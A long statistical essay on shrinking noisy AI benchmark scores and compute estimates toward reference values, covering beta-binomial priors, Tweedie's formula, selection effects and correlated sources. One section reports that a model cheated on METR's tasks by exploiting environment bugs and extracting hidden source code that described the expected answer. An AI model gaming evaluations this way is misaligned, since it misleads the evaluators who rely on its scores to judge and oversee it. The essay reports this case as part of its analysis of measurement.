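A bell curve is an awkward description of a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%. The usual variance formula for a score also fails at 0% and 100%. If a model solves 50 tasks out of 50, its estimated sampling variance is 1 × 0 / 50 = 0. The score would then get a weight of 1 and stay at 100%, even though 50 successes don't prove that the model never fails.

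The beta-binomial model works with the counts directly. It describes a model's true success rate p with a beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). A model with success rate p solves s tasks out of n with a probability proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), and its mean is

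(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like *a* + *b* imaginary tasks, of which the model solved *a*. BeerAdvocate's ten imaginary reviews worked the same way.

A Beta(14, 6) prior acts like 20 imaginary tasks, 14 of them solved, so the reference value is 14/20, or 70%. A model that solves 45 of 50 real tasks gets (14 + 45)/(20 + 50), which is 84.3%. A model that solves 450 of 500 gets 464/520, which is 89.2%. Both scored 90%, but the imaginary tasks lower the second estimate less because it is based on more real tasks. A perfect 50 out of 50 becomes 91.4%.

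The weight is n/(n + 20), or 0.71 for 50 tasks and 0.96 for 500. The formula τ²/(τ² + σ²) gives exactly the same weights when τ is 10 points, the standard deviation of a Beta(14, 6) distribution, and σ² is the average sampling variance. A narrower prior is equivalent to more imaginary tasks. The spread of 5.3 points estimated from the six models by subtraction corresponds to about 73.

The main assumption is that each task is an independent test of the same success rate. Running 50 tasks ten times each gives less information than running 500 different tasks, because repeated runs don't show how the model would do on other tasks. An analyst who enters the repeated runs as 450 successes out of 500 will shrink the estimate too little.

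Some analysts prefer to model the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, with a bell curve. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) does this in a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute that pools results across test questions. Pilditch chose this model over the beta-binomial because the computation was more reliable. The default prior for the group average is centered on a 50% success rate, and one standard deviation either way covers 18% to 82%. The bell curve's spread also has a prior, which makes the model hierarchical.

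### Tweedie's formula

All of these methods pull every score toward a single center. That can be wrong if the true values have a long tail or fall into separate clusters. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Bradley Efron examines a more flexible approach that goes back to the 1950s. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², then

posterior mean = y + σ² × (slope of log f at y)

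where f(y) is the density of reports, which describes how common reports near y are.

The proof starts from the density f(y), which adds up the probability of a report y over all possible true values. When y increases slightly, the contribution of each true value μ changes at a relative rate of (μ − y)/σ². Averaging this rate over the true values that could have produced the report gives (posterior mean − y)/σ². This average is also the slope of log f, and rearranging gives the formula.

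If reports slightly below y are more common than reports slightly above it, as in the earlier table of 100 models, y is more likely to be a lower value with an upward error than a higher value with a downward error, so the formula moves it down. When f is a bell curve, the slope is −(y − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the result is the ordinary weight formula.

The formula requires only the distribution of the reports, which an analyst can observe, not the distribution of the true values. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, which compares such corrections for genetic studies, calls this remarkable.

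*Selective Inference*, lecture notes by García Rasines, reproduces an example of Efron's with 5,000 reports. The true values follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. Both the true values and the errors have a variance of 1, and the true values have a mean of 1. For a report of 7, the ordinary formula uses a weight of one half and gives 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, but the correct answer is 6. Far out in the tail, log f falls by about 1 for each unit of y, so the right correction is about 1 however extreme the report is. The ordinary formula subtracts more as the report gets larger, so it badly underestimates cases whose true values are exceptionally high.

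When true values fall into clusters, the correct adjustment can move an estimate away from the overall average. Suppose half of a group of models truly solve 40% of tasks and the other half 80%, and the standard error is 5 points. A model reported at 76% almost certainly belongs to the stronger half. The ordinary formula lowers its estimate to 75.1%, toward the overall average of 60%, while Tweedie's formula raises it to 80%.

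The correction requires an estimate of the slope of f. García Rasines describes the usual method, which sorts the reports into bins, counts the reports in each bin and fits a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts. This works for thousands of genetic measurements but not for six models. Even in a large database, the curve is least certain at the extremes, where there are few reports and the correction matters most.

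### Does the highest score need a second correction?

If the prior is right, an analyst who has shrunk a top score doesn't need to lower it again just because it was the highest of many. The posterior already takes all of the data into account, so it doesn't change if the analyst chose which model to look at after seeing the results. The statistician Philip Dawid made this argument in 1994.

In the earlier table of 100 models, two-thirds of the reports of 10²⁶ FLOP were ten times too high. Someone who looks only at the highest reports will see reports of 10²⁶ more often, but two-thirds of those reports will still be too high. The right adjustment for a report of 10²⁶ is therefore the same whether the reader picked it at random or because it was the highest in a batch.

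Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with a simulation. He drew true values with a variance of 1 in groups of ten and added errors with a variance of 4 to produce the reports, so w should be 0.2. He kept one member at random from each of 500 groups, and the member with the highest report from each of another 500. For each one-unit increase in the report, the true value rose by an average of 0.19 among the random picks and 0.20 among the winners. The winners' reports were much higher, but a report of a given size corresponded to about the same true value, on average, in both sets of groups.

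This seems to conflict with the winner's curse, where a careful bidder lowers an estimate more when there are more competitors. The cases differ because Senn's ten members had ten different true values, whereas the oil companies were all estimating the same one. In a similar example from *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them into ten sets and reports the highest average. Even a Bayesian then has to allow for the selection.

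A developer who tests one model in ten equally good setups and publishes the best result will, on average, overstate the model's score. Suppose the reference value is 70%, τ is 5 points, each test has a standard error of 1.85 points and the published score is 81%. The ordinary formula gives an adjusted score of 79.7%. But the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so a published 81% is evidence for a score of about 78.2%. The highest of ten results also varies less than a single result would. Accounting for both facts gives an adjusted score of about 77.8%. Outsiders can make this correction only if the developer discloses the number of attempts.

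### Why the prior has to be right

Selecting the highest reports makes the errors from a wrong prior much larger. In Senn's simulation the correct weight is 0.2, but an analyst who overestimated the spread of the true values might use 0.5. For members picked at random, the errors would still average zero, because overestimates of the high ones balance underestimates of the low ones. For the member with the highest report in each group of ten, the report averages 3.44 and the true value 0.69. The analyst's estimate averages 1.72, which is too high by about one standard deviation of the true values. In a comment on Senn's 2013 article, Dawid said that selection can "enormously" inflate the effect of the choice of prior.

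A deliberately vague prior has a very large τ², so w is close to 1 and the adjustment hardly changes the top score. García Rasines points out that such a prior is a strong assumption when the reader sees only selected results, because it implies that the true value is probably so large that selection made no difference.

Even a prior that sounds modest assumes a lot. A bell curve with a stated average and spread leaves the value for any one model uncertain, but it treats the distribution of the whole population of models as known exactly. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, Senn (2012) calls such a prior "infinitely informative" about itself. The other nine members of each group had no effect in Senn's simulation because nine more noisy reports add nothing when the population is already fully known.

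In practice, analysts don't know the population that well, so the other scores should usually matter. Senn (2008) works out an example in which 100 similar drugs form a class whose average is uncertain. The highest report is 3, the other 99 average 1, and the error variance is half the total prior variance. If the prior treats the drugs as independent, the top drug's adjusted value is 2. If all of the prior variance lies between classes, so that drugs within a class are identical, that value is 1.0. If 90% of the variance lies within classes, it is 2.2. A single report can't show which prior is right, because all three give the same answer when there is only one drug.

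## How can the error of a single source be known?

The weight formula requires the source's error variance, σ², but a single report contains no information about it. A precise source and a poor one can both report 10²⁵ FLOP. Extra digits don't show that a report is more accurate, since an analyst can calculate "2.1 × 10²⁵" from a chip count that is off by half. Estimating the variance from data takes at least two reports of the same quantity.

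A large database with one report per model has the same problem. Suppose the logarithms of reported compute have a variance of 0.5 around the trend, which is the sum of the variance of real differences, τ², and the variance of errors, σ². If both follow bell curves, τ² = 0.4 and σ² = 0.1 produce the same distribution of reports as τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 0.4. But the weight is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so a report of ten times the reference value shrinks to either 6.3 or 1.6 times the reference. The analyst therefore needs information beyond these reports to estimate σ.

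### Sampling formulas for test scores

The error is easiest to estimate for test scores, because statistical theory provides a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model that scores s on n questions then has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.85 percentage points for a score of 78% on 500 tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, notes that most of the literature has reported scores as if they were exact.

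The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage, and the math test MGSM repeats each question in several languages. A model that misunderstands one passage may get a whole group of questions wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, allowing for these groups:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Allowing for groups | Ratio |
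|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

When each group has m questions and any two results within it have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. MGSM has ten questions per group, so its standard-error ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of only about 0.28. Even a modest correlation can nearly double the standard error. Correcting for correlation can also greatly change the adjustment. If the true DROP scores of comparable models had a standard deviation of 2 points, the simple formula would give a weight of 0.95 and the corrected one 0.69.

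*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals, which the beta-binomial model can supply.

METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. To get a confidence interval that allows for the similarity within families, METR repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

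An analyst can calculate σ, the standard error, from a published interval like this. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes is 0.63 orders of magnitude wide, so σ is about 0.16. This σ covers only the luck in which tasks METR included and how each attempt went.

### What repeated runs can't measure

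*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the same test again is the most obvious way to measure error, but it measures only the prediction noise.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model's chances of answering them correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in one of Miller's examples. One run has a standard error of 5.0 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 3.2, but more runs can't bring it below 2.9 because they all use the same 100 questions. An analyst who treats the ten runs as 1,000 separate questions would calculate a standard error of 1.6, half the correct 3.2.

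In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of prediction noise. They tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two sets of supporting software and two settings for randomness, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A published improvement of two or three points from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

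The standard deviation between repeated runs is smaller than the full error. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The sampling formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run at that score. If both figures are right, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, which doesn't vary between runs.

Making a model less random doesn't solve this. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation between runs at zero, which they attribute to details of computing hardware and software. Miller shows that even complete repeatability might not make the score more accurate. On true-or-false questions where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero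 makes the model always succeed on questions where that chance was above a half and always fail on the rest. Prediction noise disappears, but the variance of the data noise triples, so the standard error of a single run stays the same.

Many developers of benchmarks repeat each test only three times. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of web programming, calls its standard deviations from three runs "themselves coarse estimates". With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up software, three runs gave standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.9 points for eight agents. Eight agents with the same true standard deviation would typically show about as wide a range, so these figures don't show that the agents differ in reliability. Averaging the variances is usually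 safer than relying on each agent's own estimate. For these eight agents, it gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 3.7, provided that the agents are about equally variable.

### Checks against later truth

No sampling formula gives the error of an analyst's guess, so the best evidence is how far off the same analyst, or others using the same method, were in earlier estimates whose true values later became known.

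METR has measured the error in the human completion times behind its time horizons. Some of those times come from timing skilled people, and the rest are researchers' guesses. METR modeled each timed attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks that several people had completed to estimate how much that factor varies. To measure the error of the guesses, it used tasks that had both a guess and a timed attempt. The guesses came first, so the timings couldn't have influenced them.

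| Source of the task length | Standard deviation (natural log) | Standard deviation (log₁₀) | 80% fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 0.34 | about 3 |
| A researcher's guess | 1.05 | 0.46 | about 4 |

Guessing a task's length was not much worse than timing one person. Timing several people is much better, because the error in the average of their times falls with the square root of the number of people. With four people, 80% of averages should be within a factor of 1.6 of the true length. Errors in task lengths carry over into the time horizons, and METR's confidence intervals don't include them.

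The measurements used to check a source may contain errors too. If guesses differ from single timed attempts by 1.05 on the natural-log scale, and the attempts have an error of 0.78, then the guesses have an error of only √(1.05² − 0.78²), or 0.70. An analyst who ignores this will attribute the check's errors to the source and shrink its figures too much.

The more serious problem is that the cases with a known answer may not be typical of the rest. METR could check guesses only for tasks that someone had completed, but it relies on guesses for the tasks that nobody completed, which include most of the longest ones. People may be worse at guessing the length of a two-day project than of a 20-minute job. If so, the measured error understates the error on long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models.

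The same approach works for compute. Suppose an analyst estimates the training compute of five models, and the developers later publish the real figures. The errors are +0.5, +0.3, +0.2, 0.0 and −0.1 orders of magnitude. Their average is +0.18, which suggests that the analyst tends to overestimate by a factor of 1.5, although five cases are too few to be sure. Their standard deviation, 0.24, is the estimate of σ. If true values have a spread of 0.5 around the reference, the analyst's next figure gets a weight of 0.81. But the 95% confidence interval for σ is 0.14 to 0.69, which gives weights from 0.92 down to 0.35.

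Even five checked cases are useful, particularly because they can reveal a bias, which repeating the same method never does. They could also test the errors a source reports for its own estimates, such as Epoch AI's confidence grades. But most of the checks would involve open models, because developers of the leading closed models publish so little.

### How sensitive the test is

A precise score can still be a poor measure of capability. If a model solves almost every problem in a test, the test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The error that matters for shrinkage therefore depends on where the score falls within the test's range.

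The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a benchmark score s rises with capability C along an S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(C − D)))

D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and β is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The slope of the curve at any point is βs(1 − s). A small error in the score therefore becomes an error in capability of

error in C = error in s / (βs(1 − s))

The value of s(1 − s) falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in capability 5.3 times as large at 95%.

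A rough calculation with the code that Epoch AI publishes for its index shows how the error depends on the score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems. A score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. If the true values of comparable models have a standard deviation of 4 index points, the first estimate gets a weight of 0.97 and the second gets 0.5. An analyst who used the same σ for every score on this test would shrink the highest scores far too little.

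The calculation probably exaggerates how much larger the error in capability is at 95% than at 50%, because it assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, and they usually vary less near 100%. If sampling were the only source of error, the error at 95% would be 2.3 times as large, not 5.3 times. However, ±0.75 may be too small, because it comes from the scatter of different models around the curve, which doesn't include any luck in the choice of problems that affects all the models equally.

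On a test with 50 problems, going from 25 correct to 27 raises the log-odds of success by 0.16, while going from 47 to 49 raises it by 1.14. Two lucky answers therefore move the capability estimate about seven times as far near the top of the range as in the middle. With all 50 correct, the curve gives no finite estimate. Very low scores are equally uninformative for the same reason.

Time horizons have this problem too. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon near that length depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and the upper end of its interval can be very high.

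### When the error isn't random

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how these attempts count:

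| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The interval for its standard method implies a σ of about 0.23 orders of magnitude, but the lowest and highest estimates are 1.4 orders of magnitude apart, about six times that σ. Someone who saw only the first row couldn't tell that the estimates disagree.

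The three figures come from the same attempts by the same model, so they have no independent errors that averaging could cancel. They also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeded within the rules, which may understate its ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Averaging the three figures on a logarithmic scale, with the last taken as 270 hours, gives about 60 hours, which matches neither definition and would change if METR added a fourth scoring rule.

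Running every task another hundred times wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would make each estimate more precise without bringing the estimates closer together. Discarding the cheating attempts also leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

Shrinkage reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference value is 12 hours, about the horizon METR gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and true values have a spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude around it. With a σ of 0.23, each estimate gets a weight of 0.63. The 11.3-hour estimate stays near 12 hours, and the 270-hour estimate falls to 85. The two still differ by a factor of seven, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

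METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models. This makes the highest figure implausible, though the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember, can have an equally large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

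OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives scores of 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible: the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

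ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. The average of the two scores, 81.3%, would not describe the model's performance under either setup.

A fixed correction for the harness wouldn't work either, because the size of the effect varies. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 81 points at low effort, where they are 17.5% and 98.0%. An analyst who knows the harness should compare the score only with others from the same harness. Many reports failed to do this when GPT-6 Astra came out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6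 Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

### Sources with a common origin

Several reports that agree may still amount to one source. Any error in the unofficial figure of 25,000 chips for GPT-4 carries over to every estimate of the model's training compute that starts from it. If ten analysts publish such estimates, their agreement doesn't show that the figure is right, because they all used it.

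Correlated errors limit how much extra reports help. If n reports each have variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.9, ten reports are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and so are a thousand. In the earlier example, five independent sources that all reported ten times the reference value gave an adjusted estimate of 6.8 times the reference. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the weight on their average falls to 0.52 and the adjusted estimate to 3.3 times the reference.

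Errors can be this closely correlated even when the sources appear separate. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to act as expert statisticians. For each of several datasets, the models estimated how strongly each feature would affect an outcome, such as how a neighborhood's income affects its house prices, and gave the uncertainty of their estimates.

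The two companies' answers correlated at 0.985 on a California housing dataset and 0.991 on an artificial stress test. Each model's repeated answers agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the other model's, so querying the second company's model added almost nothing. The models also made similar errors, which agreement alone would not show. In the stress test, Zou and Liu drew the true effects at random before querying the models, so neither model had access to those values. The errors in the two companies' answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.99.

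The average of 20 answers from Gemini was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Treating the answers as independent made the result worse, because the stated uncertainty shrank with more answers while the error stayed the same. On a diabetes dataset, the share of true values inside the combined intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20.

Zou and Liu also prove that pooling can't remove a shared bias. If K reports share a bias b and each has its own independent error with variance σ², their average has

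mean squared error = b² + σ²/K

An analyst who assumes independence and no bias will report only the second term, which goes to zero as K grows. The interval then narrows around the wrong value until it almost certainly excludes the true value.

Suppose analysts' compute estimates each have a random error of a factor of three, and all of them rely on a leaked figure that is twice the true one. The average of ten estimates is too high by about two of its stated standard errors, and the average of a hundred is too high by more than six. Adding estimates makes the average look more certain because the stated standard error shrinks, but the average is still too high by a factor of two.

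The audit tested only one leading model and one smaller one for most of these comparisons, and it concerned statistical effects, not AI compute. Much of the shared error on the housing data arose because the models described each feature's effect on its own when the task was to hold the other features fixed. Removing that part of the error reduced the correlation between models' errors from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. The correlation between two reconstructions of a training run could be much lower or just as high, depending on where their inputs came from.

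The proof is more general because it doesn't depend on who or what produced the reports. No way of combining the reports can reveal an error they all share, because a different true value with no bias would produce the same reports. An analyst therefore has to trace each figure to its inputs and count reports with the same origin as one. The best check is a figure with different inputs. For example, an estimate based on a data center's electricity use can test one based on a leaked chip count.

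## What reference value should an estimate be pulled toward?

To calculate the weight, an analyst needs the source's error, a reference value, and the spread of true values around that reference. The four main candidates for an AI model's reference value are the average of similar models, a point on a trend over time, a prediction from the model's other benchmark results, and the median forecast of a panel. A good reference is one that true values tend to stay close to, even if the reported value is far from it.

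Suppose a new model reportedly scores 78% on a test, with a standard error of 6 points. The references below are invented, but assume each spread correctly describes how far true scores fall from that kind of reference.

| Reference | Value | Spread | Weight on the report | Adjusted score | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of similar models | 60% | 10 | 0.74 | 73.2% | 5.1 |
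| Point on a trend | 66% | 8 | 0.64 | 73.7% | 4.8 |
| Other benchmark results | 70% | 4 | 0.31 | 72.5% | 3.3 |
| Panel median | 63% | 9 | 0.69 | 73.4% | 5.0 |

The references differ by ten points, but the adjusted scores differ by only a little over one, because a rougher reference has a larger spread and so pulls the report a smaller fraction of the way toward it. In this example, a better reference mainly makes the answer more certain. An analyst who assumes too small a spread for a rough reference adjusts the score too far. With the group average of 60% and an assumed spread of 4 points instead of 10, the adjusted score drops to 65.5%.

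The spread should therefore come from the reference's past errors. To find them, the analyst takes earlier models that have since been measured well, works out what the same method would have predicted for each, and compares each prediction with the measurement.

### Would anyone have expected this model to differ?

An average of similar models is a fair reference only if the models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the report, one would have had no reason to expect this model to be above or below the rest of the group. Exchangeable models can still turn out to be very different, as long as nobody could have known in advance which ones would be strong.

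Size, price, release date and developer are legitimate reasons to take a model out of its group, because an analyst can know them before seeing the report. A new flagship model from OpenAI isn't exchangeable with a small model built to run on a phone, and averaging the two kinds gives a reference value that suits neither. A surprising report isn't a legitimate reason, because a large overestimate looks just like an exceptional model.

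The average of a mixed group can be badly misleading, as figures in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) illustrate. The figures come from ForecastBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about future events. Among the questions based on Wikipedia, the answer is yes about 0% of the time for questions about vaccines, 1% for large gains in chess ratings, 68% for chess rankings and 99% for swimming records. The simple average of these four rates is 42%, at least 26 points from each of them. An overall average is a reasonable starting point only for someone who knows nothing about a question except that it comes from Wikipedia.

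The usual way to account for a known difference between the new model and the reference group is to choose a narrower group or to fit a regression on features such as size and date. A narrower group has fewer members, so its average is less certain. If n models have true spread τ and measurement error σ, their average predicts a new member's true value with error variance τ² + (τ² + σ²)/n. Four close relatives with a spread of 6 points and a measurement error of 4 predict the new model to within about 7 points. Forty loosely related models with a spread of 12 and the same measurement error predict it only to within about 12. The narrow group is better here, but four models are far too few to estimate the spread, so the analyst would have to estimate it from other data.

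Fairall and Glinnan add that the pooled quantities must mean the same thing in every group. Scores from two harnesses don't meet this condition, even if both are percentages on the same test. An analyst can also pool some quantities and not others, such as the steepness of the curves behind METR's time horizons but not the horizons themselves.

### When does moving toward the reference help?

Exchangeability justifies shrinkage on average, across the group. For one particular model with true value μ and reference m, Fairall and Glinnan show that moving all the way to the reference reduces the expected squared error only if

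(μ − m)² < σ²

For the reference value m to be more accurate than the source's report, its squared distance from the truth μ must be smaller than the source's error variance σ². The report has a mean squared error of σ², while the reference always misses by μ − m, so its mean squared error is (μ − m)².

A partial adjustment that keeps weight w on the report reduces the expected squared error when

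(μ − m)² < σ² × (1 + w)/(1 − w)

The condition holds for any weight, including one that an analyst has chosen badly.

| Weight on the report | Helps if the truth is within | Largest possible cut in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 standard errors of the reference | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 19% |

Pulling an estimate heavily toward the reference can remove nearly all of its error, but only for models that really are close to the reference. A light adjustment is hard to get wrong but improves the estimate only slightly.

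Suppose a new model is a true outlier, with a time horizon of 16 hours when the reference is 4 hours. The source's error is 0.16 orders of magnitude, about what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies. The analyst assumes that true horizons spread around the reference by the same amount, so the report and the reference each get a weight of 0.5. A correct report of 16 hours then becomes an estimate of 8 hours. On the logarithmic scale, the mean squared error rises from 0.026 for the raw report to 0.097, almost four times as much. Moving all the way to 4 hours would raise it to 0.36, or 14 times the raw report's error.

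For a model whose true horizon is 4 hours, the same rule cuts the mean squared error from 0.026 to 0.006. The gains on about four such models therefore offset the added error on the one outlier. With this weight, the adjustment reduces the mean squared error for any model whose true horizon is between 2.1 and 7.6 hours.

Nobody can check the condition directly, because it depends on the true value, but shrinking does less harm to an outlier's estimate when there are more measurements. If a second independent test of the same quality also gives 16 hours, the weight on the average of the two tests rises to two-thirds and the adjusted horizon rises to 10 hours. With four such tests, the adjusted horizon is 12 hours.

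### Which part of the trend?

AI models improve quickly, so the average of last year's models is usually too low for this year's. A trend line corrects for the date, but the result depends on which years the analyst uses to fit it.

In January 2026, METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates imply annual growth by a factor of about 3.6 and 17, respectively. Suppose both trend lines pass through 4 hours today. The reference value for a model released in six months is then 7.6 hours on the slow trend and 16.5 hours on the fast one. If a source reports 16 hours for that model and the weight is 0.5, the adjusted horizon is 11 hours using the slow trend or 16 hours using the fast one. After a full year, the two reference values differ by a factor of almost five.

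If growth has sped up, a straight line fitted to the whole series runs below the latest models, so it gives a reference value that starts too low and rises too slowly.

Training compute has also grown faster since the transformer appeared in 2017. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to show that compute grew tenfold every five years before then (a factor of 1.6 a year) and tenfold every 1.2 years afterward (a factor of 6.8 a year).

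Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows how much an outdated trend can matter. The leading score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. An analyst still using a trend fitted in April 2024 would have had a reference almost 12 points too low by December 2025. With a weight of 0.5, this would have lowered a perfectly accurate report by about 6 points. That is almost five months of progress at the newer pace, and by the rough conversion Epoch gave when it launched the index, it would cut the time horizon by more than half.

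Using only recent data makes a fitted slope noisier. If models appear at a steady rate, the slope's standard error is proportional to the window's length to the power −1.5, so halving the window makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. Two or three lucky results near the end of a short window can look like an acceleration. An analyst who tries several windows and picks the steepest slope also tends to overestimate the trend, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

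A fairer way to choose a window is to fit each one using only the data available at several earlier dates, then see which best predicted the models that followed. But no window can reveal a change in pace until enough new models have come out. In April 2024, the old trend was probably the best reference anyone had.

New reports can show that a trend is out of date. If the reference trend is still right and the errors are independent, eight new models in a row will come out above it only about once in 256 times. This check works only if it includes every comparable new model, because record-breaking reports are above the trend partly by selection. Similarly, a line fitted only to past records is too high as a reference for an ordinary model, because it describes what record models score, including their luck.

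A trend can also be wrong for one model while holding for the others, as with the estimated training compute of GPT-5.

### Predicting a score from other tests

A model's results on other benchmarks are often the most informative reference, because they concern the same model. For example, an analyst can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the model's capability from all the other benchmarks, then use Epoch's S-shaped curve to predict its score on the benchmark in question.

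Suppose a model's other results put its capability at 155, and a new benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. The developer reports 78% on 50 tasks, which corresponds to a capability of 162.7 with a standard error of 3.4. If models' performance on one benchmark typically differs from their overall capability by 4 index points, the reported result gets a weight of 0.58. The adjusted capability is 159.4, which corresponds to a score of 72%.

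The index should leave out the new report. If the report were one of four equally weighted results, including it would raise the model's estimated capability from 155 to about 157, and the analyst would be pulling the report toward a value already based partly on it. The published ECI score includes every result Epoch has for the model, so when a model has few results, an analyst should refit the index without the new one.

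A single number can't describe a specialized model's abilities. A model trained mainly for programming will do better on a coding test than its overall index predicts, and shrinking its score toward that prediction would wrongly treat part of the difference as luck. Statisticians often handle this with latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Psychologists developed factor models to study people, and Kearns argues that they work poorly for AI models because size affects performance on almost everything, so the main "ability" they find is often just a stand-in for size.

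Scaling laws, the other common method, predict performance from a model's size. A later variant replaces size with a summary of the model's benchmark scores. Kearns objects that this variant ignores measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks used to build it and predicts new ones less well.

Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model". It uses an AI model's size to help estimate its abilities, then predicts each benchmark score from those abilities, allowing for error. Kearns fits this model and the two separate approaches to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The combined model predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method, and it removed the dominant factor that had mostly reflected size.

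This structure suits shrinkage well because it separates real ability from error in the test. It is harder to apply to leading closed models, whose developers often don't publish parameter counts. For those models, the analyst has to rely mainly on other test results, or use a size estimate that is itself a noisy single-source figure.

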